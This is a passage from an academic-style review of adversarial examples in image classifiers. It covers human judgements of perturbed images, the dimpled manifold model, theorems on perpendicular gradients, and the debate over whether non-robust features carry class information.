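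Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often becomes apparent when something people took for granted stops being true. "Mother" was easy to apply when the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once these could be different women, speakers could decide the new cases one way or the other, let the word take on more than one sense, or coin terms such as "gestational mother".

People also assume that the overall shape and the finest detail in a photograph both come from whatever was in front of the camera. In an adversarial image, the shape might come from an omelette and some of the detail from an attacker's search for changes that make a classifier output "cat". People have no settled practice for judging how cat-like that omelette is, but they still say the picture shows an omelette, without making a new decision about how to use the word. A concept can lack a settled application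 in remote cases and still apply definitely in nearby ones, so open texture doesn't excuse errors on near-copies of photographs.

Many philosophers think that terms for natural kinds, such as "gold", are exceptions to open texture because science can discover exactly where they apply. Even if "cat" is such a term, "picture of a cat" is less likely to be one, because no discovery about cats would settle whether a particular pattern of pixels depicts a cat.

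### What people do with images that show nothing

Zhou and Firestone tested people on images well away from ordinary photographs. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people, using five published sets of adversarial images. Some were "fooling" images, abstract patterns or coloured static that a network confidently labels as objects. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 such patterns, each with the network's label and a label taken at random from another pattern. They guessed which label the machine had chosen and were right 74% of the time, against 50% for chance. In another experiment, people labelled each image themselves, choosing from all 48 labels. Ninety per cent of them agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

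Zhou and Firestone took this as evidence that human and machine classification are more alike than adversarial images suggest. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data and found much less agreement. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person guessing at random would match the network about once, so Zhou and Firestone's measure counted anyone who matched it twice as above chance. By that measure, even participants who couldn't see the images would have shown about 45% agreement. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the network on half the images. Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average share of images on which people and the network agreed.

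| What people saw | Choices | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, with the network's label and a random one | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, with the network's first and second choices | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, with all 48 labels ("What is this?") | 48 | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
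| Three-dimensional objects with an altered texture | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

People agreed with the network more often than chance in every row, but agreement varied a great deal from image to image. On the patterns with 48 labels, a few images account for much of the agreement. One that the network called a chain-link fence, for example, looks like a chain-link fence. On 21 of the 48 patterns, people agreed with the network no more often than chance.

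Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels that didn't fit an image's colour or shape, so they chose alternatives that did fit. For a bright orange curve that the network called a volcano, they offered people "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could involve an orange curve. Across ten such images, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The network was still more than 99% confident in its answer with all 1,000 of its labels available.

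They also generated new static-like images that two networks confidently classified as objects. People saw three of these images at a time, beside photographs of an object, and had to pick the one that the network had classified as that object. Their accuracy was no better than chance overall, and not significantly better than chance for any single image. Zhou and Firestone got a different result with static, but they used only eight images and noticed that some contained a small object-like shape near the centre. How much people can recognise in static seems to depend on the method used to generate it.

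None of these tasks fully measures whether people apply a concept, because people had to pick an answer in all of them and were guessing a machine's answer in most. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use the features in such images for their own categorisations, even if they could recognise them. Zhou and Firestone similarly note that a cloud can look *like* a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, and they doubt that people truly recognised most of the images in their experiments. People will say which label suits a pattern best if they are forced to choose, but they would presumably say that most of the patterns show none of these things if they had that option.

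### A graded answer

How well a human concept applies to an image off the manifold depends on the image's distance from the manifold, though distance is only a rough guide. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch in which a pineapple replaces the bird. Adding random noise with the same Euclidean length as this change leaves the goldfinch plainly visible.

Human concepts still apply to images close to the manifold. When a photograph is altered within the usual perturbation limit, and often well beyond it, people give it the same label as before and don't need to extend or revise the concept. The claim that off-manifold images have no right answer is therefore false for these images. The weaker claim, that natural images gave the classifier no evidence about the right answer, could still be true, because it doesn't depend on whether human labels apply off the manifold.

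At an intermediate distance, the label depends on what people see. In a follow-up test, Veerabadran and colleagues gave people unlimited time to say whether photographs altered by 32 steps showed a cat or a dog. People were wrong 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% when the researchers flipped the perturbation, which largely removes its effect on networks. Most of these pictures had kept their class, unlike most of the hand-altered digits. Other images divide viewers. An error at this distance counts against a classifier only if people agree on the label, which researchers can't determine from the distance alone.

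People can easily say that an image of pure noise is not a cat, but they have no easy answer when asked which of ten things it shows. A standard classifier performs only the second task, because it must assign every image to one of a fixed set of classes. Human judgement therefore supports the concept-divergence argument more strongly when the argument cites misclassified copies of photographs than when it cites noise that a classifier labels as a bird.

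## How does the dimpled manifold model explain adversarial examples?

A classifier can fit the labels on natural images and still behave in many different ways off the manifold, yet the decision boundaries of trained networks consistently pass very close to almost every photograph. Shamir and colleagues proposed the dimpled manifold model, or dimple hypothesis, to explain how ordinary training produces such boundaries. In their model, the boundary lies along the manifold of natural images, almost touching it, instead of cutting across it. The boundary bends slightly to one side or the other around the training images.

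### A sheet inside a cube

Shamir and colleagues think drawings of classifiers mislead people because the data vary in every direction shown. These drawings usually show a flat square with clusters of red and blue points and a curve running between them. The only way to change a red point's label is to move it a long way towards the blue points, so it is hard to see how a tiny change could be enough.

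They therefore add a direction in which the data don't vary. Their training points lie on a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube with sides of length 1, in red and blue clusters arranged like the squares of a chessboard. The network has to label every point in the cube, but it trains only on points from the sheet. Its decision boundary could consist of vertical walls that follow curves between the clusters. A red point would then keep its label at any height, and an attacker would have to move it along the sheet and across a wall to change that label.

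The network they trained instead learned a nearly horizontal boundary close to the whole sheet, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones. It classified points above the boundary as red and points below it as blue.

The way training corrects mistakes could explain this shape. If the boundary starts well above the sheet, the whole sheet is on the blue side, so the network gets the blue clusters right and the red clusters wrong. Each correction lowers the boundary over a red cluster, and nothing raises it over a blue one. If the boundary starts below the sheet, the network gets the blue clusters wrong, and corrections raise the boundary. Either way, the boundary moves towards the sheet during this first phase, called the clinging phase. In the slower dimpling phase that follows, the boundary develops shallow bumps that put each cluster on its correct side. Shamir and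 colleagues, who named these phases, compare the boundary to a thin piece of metal that training shapes with many light hammer blows.

They watched both phases in a network with one hidden layer of 4,000 neurons, using points on a line in a plane and points on a sheet in a cube. In both cases the boundary came very close to the data within the first few of 200 passes through the training set, and the dimples formed later.

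### Why steep slopes might help

In the model, the network's score also changes very steeply in directions perpendicular to the manifold. Suppose the score for "red" near the sheet is g times the height above the boundary, and the training targets are 5 at the red clusters and −5 at the blue ones. To meet these targets, the boundary has to pass 5/g below each red cluster and 5/g above each blue one. If g is 50, the dimples are 0.1 deep, a tenth of the height of the cube, and the boundary has to bend sharply between neighbouring clusters. If g is 5,000, the dimples are only 0.001 deep and the boundary is almost flat.

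Shamir and colleagues argue that networks develop steep gradients perpendicular to the image manifold because these let the decision boundary fit the training examples with shallow dimples, which are easier to produce than deep ones. The depth of a dimple is also the distance an attacker has to move an image to cross the boundary, so shallower dimples bring adversarial examples closer.

This argument has a gap. A flatter boundary is a simpler surface, but it doesn't follow that the network has a simpler function to learn. A larger g flattens the boundary but leaves every score on the sheet the same, so the score still has to fall from 5 to −5 between a red cluster and its blue neighbour. Similarly, under the theorem of Anders and colleagues, the same scores on a manifold can go with very different slopes off it.

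### What the model accounts for

If the boundary stays very close to the manifold, adversarial examples are no longer surprising. A photograph of a cat is far from every photograph of guacamole, but very close to a region just off the manifold that the network labels "guacamole". An attacker moves the image a tiny distance perpendicular to the manifold to reach the boundary, and about the same distance again to make the network confident in the wrong label. With many classes there is a boundary for each pair, and Shamir and colleagues expect these boundaries to have different perpendicular directions. One photograph can therefore be close to regions with many different wrong labels.

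The model also suggests why the changes look like noise. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, moving in a typical direction perpendicular to the one that leads towards guacamole changes thousands of colour values slightly. If the whole change has length 1, each value moves by only about 0.018, and the pattern need not look green or mushy.

An appendix by Shamir and colleagues gives another reason why adversarial perturbations look like noise. When the attacker's limit applies to each colour value separately, the usual method makes every change the same size, so faint changes in the background become as large as those on the object. When the limit applies to the perturbation's Euclidean length instead, the changes concentrate on the object and form a halo around its outline. Some of the noisy look therefore comes from how the attack is limited, not from the shape of the decision boundary.

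Adversarial training has a simple interpretation in this model. It adds images about 2ε off the manifold and gives them their original labels, so the dimples have to become about 2ε deeper. That takes more training, and the boundary has to turn more sharply between neighbouring examples of different classes. It may then miss some small clusters, which would explain why adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Once the dimples are deep, the shortest route across the boundary runs partly along the manifold, so successful perturbations should start to resemble the target class. Researchers had already seen this resemblance in robust networks. (Shamir and colleagues also use the model to reinterpret an experiment in which networks learn from mislabelled adversarial images.)

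### The ancestor of the model

Tanay and Griffin had argued five years earlier that adversarial examples arise where a decision boundary extends beyond the data and lies close to it. They analysed flat boundaries, which can come close to the data only by tilting.

They measure the tilt against a simple classifier, which computes the average image of each class and gives a new image the label of the nearer average. Its boundary crosses the line between the two averages at the midpoint, at a right angle. If another flat boundary through that midpoint differs from it by an angle δ, the distance from each average to this second boundary is proportional to cos δ, so it approaches zero as δ approaches 90 degrees. In the linear example with a ≈ 9.95, δ is about 84 degrees.

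Tanay and Griffin also constructed a task without adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half. Changing its answer required turning the right half visibly grey and then towards the other colour. The images had 10,000 pixels, so using a linear classifier on high-dimensional inputs is not enough to produce adversarial examples.

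A flat boundary tilts as a whole, but a dimpled one can bend differently around each cluster. Shamir and colleagues regard the dimpled boundary, seen up close between two training points, as an example of tilting. Tanay and Griffin attribute the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting, but in the dimpled manifold model they are a normal result of successful training.

### Experiments on images

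The decision boundary of a network with thousands of inputs can't be seen directly, so Shamir and colleagues measured its average distance from test images as a network trained on CIFAR-10. The distance fell rapidly in the first few passes through the data, then fluctuated without falling further. This fits a clinging phase followed by a dimpling phase. However, the distance was already small before training began, and they didn't report the distance from images off the manifold. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the curve whether the boundary moved towards natural images in particular.

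To approximate the manifold, they used an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each image into a short code and a decoder turns the code back into an image. The decoder's possible outputs form a surface with as many dimensions as the code has numbers. They found the directions along this surface near a given photograph by slightly changing each number in its code and recording how the decoded image changed.

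The codes had 16 numbers for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and 128 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 colour values each, the codes had 3,584 numbers. To keep the task simple, they trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder only on planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only on goldfish and white sharks.

Shamir and colleagues then ran a standard attack that repeatedly takes small steps towards a misclassification. One version could move in any direction, another kept only the part of each step perpendicular to the approximate manifold, and a third kept only the part along it. They report the average Euclidean length of the change each version needed.

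| Dataset | Any direction | Off the manifold only | Along the manifold only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.300 | 0.305 | 1.87 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 |

The necessary change was barely longer when the attacker avoided directions along the manifold, but about four to six times as long when the attacker could use only those directions.

The two kinds of change also looked different. Off-manifold changes to photographs were faint noise around the object, while on-manifold changes resembled the target class. The on-manifold attack added a ring at the top of a 7 to turn it into a 9, and recoloured a plane's wings and gave it a narrow neck to turn it into a bird. On ImageNet the changes were too small to see without amplification, but one coloured a small object in a shark's jaws orange, like a goldfish.

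The resemblance needs careful interpretation. If a ring turns a 7 into something people read as a 9, the classifier's new answer is correct and the image isn't an adversarial example. The autoencoder may also contribute to the effect. Compression mostly discards fine detail, so changes along the decoder's surface tend to look like smooth patches of colour rather than speckle, whichever network is under attack.

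### How much do the numbers show?

In June 2021 Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, published a 74-minute review of the first version of Shamir and colleagues' paper. He disagreed with it, proposed a rival "Stretchy Feature Model", and questioned whether it had debunked Goodfellow's picture of adversarial examples. He also published his replication code. In the abstract of that first version, Shamir and colleagues particularly emphasized their claim that adversarial perturbations are roughly perpendicular to the manifold.

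This claim is less informative than it sounds, because nearly every direction in a high-dimensional space is roughly perpendicular to a manifold of much lower dimension. Suppose the gradient of a network's score pointed in a random direction, unrelated to the manifold. If the space has n dimensions and the manifold has k, about √(k/n) of the gradient's length would lie along the manifold. If the score is also nearly linear over such short distances, an attack confined to the manifold would need a change √(n/k) times as long as an unrestricted one.

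For the three autoencoders, the factor expected by chance is 7.0 on MNIST, 4.9 on CIFAR-10 and 6.5 on ImageNet. The measured factors were 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7, so attacks along the manifold were easier than expected by chance on MNIST and ImageNet, and harder on CIFAR-10.

Shamir and colleagues recognise the problem when they measure the angles of unrestricted perturbations, so they compare them with the angles of random vectors. Again, only the CIFAR-10 perturbations were more perpendicular to the manifold than random ones. They also found that the part of a perturbation along the manifold produced only 8%, 4% and 2% of its effect on the scores. But with a random gradient, that part would produce about k/n of the effect, which is 2%, 4% and 2%.

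These results still show a weakness in the networks, since an ideal classifier would hardly respond to perpendicular changes. The experiments give good evidence that the networks fail to ignore perpendicular directions. Under the dimpled manifold model, however, networks also develop a special sensitivity to those directions, and only the CIFAR-10 result favours this.

The approximation of the manifold is also coarse. The average distance between a CIFAR-10 image and its decoded copy was 7.88, about 26 times the length of the adversarial change. For ImageNet, it was 38.76, about 260 times the length. The mean squared errors that Shamir and colleagues report would imply smaller distances, about 0.55 and 3.9, but even these exceed the adversarial changes. Either way, the photographs were further from the decoder's surface than from their adversarial examples. The surface may still be roughly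 parallel to the real manifold, but the experiment can't show which images were on that manifold.

### A theorem about flat data

Melamed and colleagues proved part of the picture for a simple case. Their network has one hidden layer of m neurons and computes

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x),

and the sign of N(x) gives the label. The data lie exactly on a flat subspace through the origin, in a space of d dimensions, with ℓ directions perpendicular to the subspace. Each weight vector wᵢ starts with random entries of variance 1/d, and training adjusts only these vectors. The output weights uᵢ stay fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m.

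As with a in the linear example, training never changes the perpendicular part of any wᵢ, so the random starting values remain in the trained network. If k neurons are active at a data point, meaning that they contribute to the output there, then with high probability the perpendicular part of the gradient has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md).

With 3,052 perpendicular directions out of 3,072 and half the neurons active, this is about 0.5.

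A second theorem shows that small perturbations can exploit this gradient. For a point x on the subspace, let k′ be the number of active neurons whose output weights favour the opposite label. With high probability, some perpendicular change flips the label and has a length of at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ).

This change has the same direction for every point with a given label and the opposite direction for points with the other label. This agrees with the dimpled manifold model, in which moving down turns every red point blue and moving up turns every blue point red.

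The second theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which limits a network with CIFAR-10's dimensions to at most eight hidden neurons. If a quarter of them are active and push the output towards the wrong label, the guaranteed length is about 45 times the network's output, whereas two random images of that size are only about 23 apart. The guarantee becomes useful only in much larger spaces, because the length of a typical input grows faster than the output at the points closest to being misclassified. Melamed and colleagues describe the restriction on width as a limitation of their proof method, and the result about the gradient doesn't need it.

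They also proved that the vulnerability depends on the starting weights. If these have standard deviation β, the perpendicular gradient is at most

β√(2kℓ/m).

Reducing β from the standard 1/√d to 1/(d√2) brings this below 1/√d, which is about 0.018 for CIFAR-10. If the output is of moderate size, an attacker would then need a change comparable in length to the input. Regularisation has the same effect, as it did in the linear example.

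Small experiments supported this. With seven training points on a line and 25 on a plane, standard training left the boundary close to the data in the perpendicular direction. Smaller starting weights or regularisation moved it much further away. Smaller starting weights had the same effect on a three-layer network trained on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space as on the one trained on handwritten digits.

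The theorem supports the claim that perpendicular gradients are large, but gives a different reason for them. Shamir and colleagues say that networks develop these gradients because the gradients help training. In the theorem, they come from perpendicular weights that training leaves at their random initial values.

Both explanations can be right. The sheet in the cube sits at a height of 0.5, so gradient descent changes the weights on height. If the sheet were at height zero, gradient descent would not change those weights, as in the linear example. Whether training creates the steep slopes or they existed before it can therefore depend on where the origin of the coordinates is, which has nothing to do with what the data contain.

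### From flat sheets to photographs

Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem. The toy data also differ from photographs in that their classes are arranged like a chessboard, which is about as tangled as two classes can be, so simple walls between the clusters would need many corners. When the classes are easy to separate along the manifold, the boundary may not stay close to it. Shamir and colleagues mention a synthetic case with a simple linear division in which adversarial perturbations lay entirely along the manifold. They suggest that MNIST perturbations are less perpendicular to the manifold than random ones for a similar reason, because a linear classifier can do well on MNIST.

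Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) offer a rival explanation in which this condition is central, in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*. They call features that vary a lot "on-manifold" and features that vary little "off-manifold", even if the off-manifold features carry information about the class. For example, wing length separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. To tell these apart, a classifier needs a feature such as the presence of a beak, which varies much less.

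Gradient descent learns such features slowly. In their analysis, the number of steps needed to learn the low-variance features grows with the square of the ratio between the two standard deviations, so a ratio of 100 means about 10,000 times as many steps. A network can reach almost perfect accuracy long before it learns to use the beak properly, and until then its boundary stays close to the data. On this view, the boundary is close because training is unfinished, whereas in the dimpled manifold model, training settles on such a boundary.

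To test this, Haldar and colleagues kept training long after accuracy had stopped improving. On CIFAR-10, after 4,000 passes through the data, an ordinarily trained network kept about 60% accuracy under attacks of up to 8/255, where such networks usually score zero. However, their attack follows the gradient of the loss, which can become too small to follow when a network is extremely confident. A more varied set of attacks might find errors that this one missed. Networks with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals between layers, gained no robustness from the extra training.

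Haldar and colleagues also point out that reducing the data's dimensions, which removes empty directions, doesn't make networks as robust as expected. This suggests that empty directions aren't the only cause of adversarial examples.

Other measurements give the dimpled manifold model partial support:

- *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) found that the directions in which training data vary most contribute very little to adversarial perturbations. This supports the claim that the perturbations leave the manifold, but it doesn't test for dimples. The perturbations also pointed in similar directions for different networks, which may help explain why they transfer. Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main problem that their model leaves open.
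- *Persistent Classification* (2024) measured the angles at which straight lines cross the decision boundary. Lines from test images to adversarial examples crossed it closer to a right angle than lines between two test images did. A boundary lying along the manifold would produce this pattern, although straight lines between photographs also leave a curved manifold.
- *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) derived limits on the size of the perturbations needed to fool a network. As the number of input dimensions grows, the limit on the change to any single pixel shrinks to zero off the manifold but not along it. The limits on Euclidean length are comparable in both cases, so the advantage of leaving the manifold depends partly on how one measures the change.

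Recent results from Salvatore and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the claim that the decision boundary clings to the image manifold. They measured how far an image must be changed before a network confidently classifies it as a truck, starting from either photographs of other things or random static. Across a range of networks, the distance from photographs was only slightly shorter. If the boundary were especially close to natural images, that distance should have been much shorter. The test isn't decisive, because it measured the distance to a region of at least 90% confidence, not to the nearest boundary. But it suggests that a standard network's boundaries may be close to almost every input, without being especially close to the manifold.

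The same work casts doubt on the idea that adversarial training only deepens the dimples. The set of inputs that the most robust networks confidently assign to a class has only about 250 dimensions, compared with 3,060 for the standard network. Deeper dimples near the manifold wouldn't obviously change so much of the space far from it. Part of the difference may come from the 90% confidence threshold, which is harder for the robust networks to reach because they are less confident.

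Salvatore and colleagues also argue that accounts in which networks fail only off the manifold are incomplete, because adversarial examples also exist on it. The dimpled manifold model allows for on-manifold errors, since a dimple can be missing or in the wrong place, but it doesn't predict where those errors will occur.

The results on flat subspaces and toy data therefore show that training can produce a boundary that classifies the data correctly but lies very close to them. For photographs, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that networks are sensitive to changes in the many directions in which natural images hardly vary. It is still unsettled whether the networks' boundaries follow the manifold and form dimples around it.

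### Cats that look like no cat

If the dimpled manifold model is right, a classifier can separate natural images almost perfectly and still learn a concept of "cat" that consists mostly of images no one would call cats. Natural images of cats fill only a tiny part of the region the classifier labels "cat". The rest of the region includes images that differ only slightly from photographs of dogs, planes and guacamole, as well as images that look like static.

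This makes the mismatch in the concept-divergence argument very large, but less informative about the network's concept of a cat. A "cat" region lies beside a picture of guacamole because the decision boundary runs along the whole manifold and has to pass close to every image on it, not because the network detected catlike features in the guacamole.

We may learn little about a concept from the size of such a region. Salvatore and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They collected images that CLIP scored as matching "a photo of a bedroom" far better than real photographs usually match their descriptions, and did the same for a meaningless string of letters. Both sets looked like noise, and both had more than 135,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528. The region for the meaningless string was as large as the one for bedrooms, even though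 the string gave CLIP no concept to learn.

In the dimpled manifold model, what a network has learned about cats is in the outline of the dimples, which determines where natural images change from "cat" to "not cat". The model explains this outline least. Shamir and colleagues suggest that gentle bending produces broad bumps that cover several training examples and the space between them, so new images nearby also get the right label. But their CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labeled about 93% of new photographs, so its dimples must follow the real divisions between classes even across parts of the manifold that contained no training examples.

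## Are off-manifold perturbations meaningless, or do they carry class information?

In the dimpled manifold model, an attack moves an image in directions that have nothing to do with what the image shows. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many perturbations do contain information about the class they push an image towards. They claim that photographs of cats contain faint patterns that predict the label "cat", and that networks learn to use these patterns even though people don't notice them. If so, the network's concept of a cat differs from the human one even for ordinary photographs, which lie on the data manifold.

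### Useful patterns that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and f averages zero over natural images. The feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over natural images. This means that f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The feature is also robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change δ to every image:

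E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails this second test is *non-robust*. It helps predict the labels of natural images, but a small change to an image can make it indicate the wrong label. Ordinary training uses any feature that predicts the label to lower the loss, so it does not favor a cat's ears over an equally predictive faint texture.

### The relabelling experiment

To find out whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures whose labels looked wrong.

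1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. They picked a target class for each training photograph and perturbed the photograph slightly until the network gave it that class.
3. They labelled each perturbed photograph with its target class. A picture in which people still see a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, then tested it on unmodified photographs with their correct labels.

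In one version, they picked the target classes at random. In another, every class had a fixed target, so all the dogs, for example, got the same wrong label. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
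| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result for fixed targets is more surprising, because there the visible content of a picture also predicts its wrong label. A network that learned only from visible content would give every unmodified dog the wrong label that dogs had in training, and would score close to zero.

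Gabriel Goh pointed out a weakness in the random version in a set of replies to the paper published by the online journal *Distill*. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. Assigning labels at random removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then shifts the feature slightly towards the target class, which restores a little of that correlation. A new network could learn from this trace of an ordinary, visible feature. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that this can happen, but reply that the fixed version controls for it because a shift of 0.1 can't outweigh a value of 1 that points to the wrong answer.

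The effect also appears in medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random version on five collections of them. The new networks reached 59.24% accuracy on a set of tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on a set of chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Goh's objection applies to these figures too.

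### Real information in an impossible picture

A perturbation can carry real information about a class and still take an image off the manifold. Suppose the images of a class called "plus" have one bold coordinate with the value 0.5 and 3,000 faint coordinates with the value 0.015. In the class "minus", all these values have the opposite sign. A simple linear classifier trained on such images gives each coordinate a weight proportional to its value in "plus" images. If the weights equal those values, the score of a "plus" image is

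0.5² + 3,000 × 0.015² = 0.25 + 0.675 = 0.925.

An attacker lowers every faint coordinate by 0.03, just within the usual limit of 8/255. The faint coordinates change sign, the score becomes 0.25 − 0.675 = −0.425, and the classifier outputs "minus". No natural image combines a bold coordinate of 0.5 with faint coordinates of −0.015, so the altered image is off the manifold. Yet every coordinate the attacker changed helps predict the class of natural images.

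The same example reproduces the relabelling result. If the altered "plus" images are labelled "minus" and vice versa, a new classifier trained on them learns a weight of −0.5 for the bold coordinate and 0.015 for each faint one. It scores an unmodified "plus" image at −0.25 + 0.675 = 0.425, so it classifies the image correctly even though its weight for the bold coordinate has the wrong sign.

This matters for the claim that training data contain no evidence about how to label inputs off the manifold. Unlike in the earlier linear example, the data here vary in the directions the attacker uses, and the labels favour the weights that the attacker exploits. But the data contain no images in which the bold and faint coordinates disagree, so they don't establish which one should determine the label when that happens, though people go by the bold one.

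If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the off-manifold reply explains only part of the difference. The altered image may be a case that training never covered, but the network and the human viewer were already relying on different features when they agreed about the original. So their concepts, understood as internal features, differ even where they apply to the same photographs.

It is less clear how alien those features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small, predictive details that people also use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) found that averaging the perturbations from several networks can bring out a recognisable shape, such as a frog. A single perturbation may therefore look like noise partly because each network adds some noise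 of its own. The parts of a perturbation that people could identify also misled networks more than the rest did, although they covered less of the image.

### Could a shifted boundary explain the result?

Shamir and colleagues explain the relabelling experiment without assuming that natural images contain hidden patterns. Suppose the natural images lie on a sheet at height 0, and the original network's boundary is at height −1 below each cat image and at height 1 above each guacamole image. The attack moves the cats down to −2 and the guacamole up to 2. The new network then trains on cats at −2 labelled "guacamole" and guacamole at 2 labelled "cat".

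According to Shamir and colleagues, the new boundary first clings to this warped sheet and then forms dimples of the usual depth. It ends up at a height of −1 near the cats, which is 1 above the lowered images, and at a height of 1 near the guacamole, which is 1 below the raised images. The original network's boundary was in the same place, so the new network also labels the original images correctly. On this reading, the perturbations carry information about the original network's boundary and none about cats, and the experiment doesn't reveal a difference of concept on natural images.

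The new network could instead learn a simpler, flat boundary at height 0. It would separate the lowered cats from the raised guacamole with twice the margin, but it would run through the unmodified images and so couldn't classify them. The explanation therefore depends on the new boundary following the warped sheet, which Shamir and colleagues show in a schematic drawing but don't test separately.

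They add that their explanation needn't contradict Ilyas and colleagues' explanation, and in an appendix they associate non-robust features with the off-manifold directions. This can't be strictly true, because a direction in which natural images never vary can't help predict their labels. It could be roughly true if natural images vary a little in those directions, as they do in the example with faint coordinates.

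Another reply in *Distill*, by Eric Wallace, describes the experiment as a form of distillation, in which a new network learns to copy an old one from its outputs. Engstrom and colleagues respond that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one can't be copying the old one's weights. They accept that it may be copying features, but argue that it would do badly on natural images if those features weren't useful there. This argument is more convincing against copied noise than against copied dimples, because a boundary with the right dimples does classify natural images correctly.

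### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, suggests that the direction an attack follows has a "feature component" along the manifold and a "random component" off it. In an attack that turns a dog into a plane, for instance, the feature component may make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Standard attacks follow both components, and Nakkiran looked for a way to follow only the random one.

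Nakkiran trained a CIFAR-10 network f to attack, and ten more networks f₁, …, f₁₀ of the same design from different random starting weights. For an image x with true label y, the attack looked for a small change that minimised

L(f, x, target) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where L is the loss. Lowering the first term moves f towards the target class. Lowering the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct answer, so the attack has to find a mistake peculiar to f. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets, giving every image the label of the next class in the list.

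| | Standard attack, 8/255 per value | Nakkiran's attack, 8/255 per value | Standard attack, Euclidean length 2.5 | Nakkiran's attack, Euclidean length 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools f | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Gets the target label from a freshly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| After relabelling: accuracy on correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| After relabelling: accuracy on next-class labels | 40.4% | 75.9% | 27.3% | 70.8% |

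Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fooled f but rarely fooled another network. A network trained on them learned to give dogs the next class's label, as a person would have from the same pictures. These perturbations exploit mistakes specific to f and seem to contain no usable information about the target class.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing a network's accidental faults won't be enough. They also take Nakkiran's result as support, since the perturbations that other networks ignored were the ones from which a new network learned nothing. They add that in the fixed version, new networks follow the hidden patterns more than the visible content. Nakkiran's figures for the standard attack support this only under the Euclidean limit, where the correct labels scored 33.2% and the visible rule 27.3%.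 Under the per-value limit, the visible rule scored 40.4% and the correct labels 23.7%.

The experiment doesn't establish where the manifold lies. Nakkiran's method removes whatever the other ten networks respond to, which is not necessarily the part of the perturbation along the manifold, because networks with the same design might also respond similarly to off-manifold changes.

Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust one with the same values on all natural images, so by that definition every dataset has non-robust features. Anders and colleagues' theorem similarly involves functions that agree on the data but differ elsewhere. Engstrom and colleagues concede a version of this point, but argue that such artificial features couldn't produce their results. An attack would reverse only the useless part of the feature,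 so a new network trained on the attacked images would learn nothing that helped on unmodified ones.

A second construction shows that adversarial examples can arise even when the data have no fragile patterns. Nakkiran made images that were either all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran then trained a large network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted even the wrong labels. Changes of 0.01 were enough to change its answer on almost all test images. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. This suggests that overfitting caused the adversarial examples, as in Tanay and Griffin's account.

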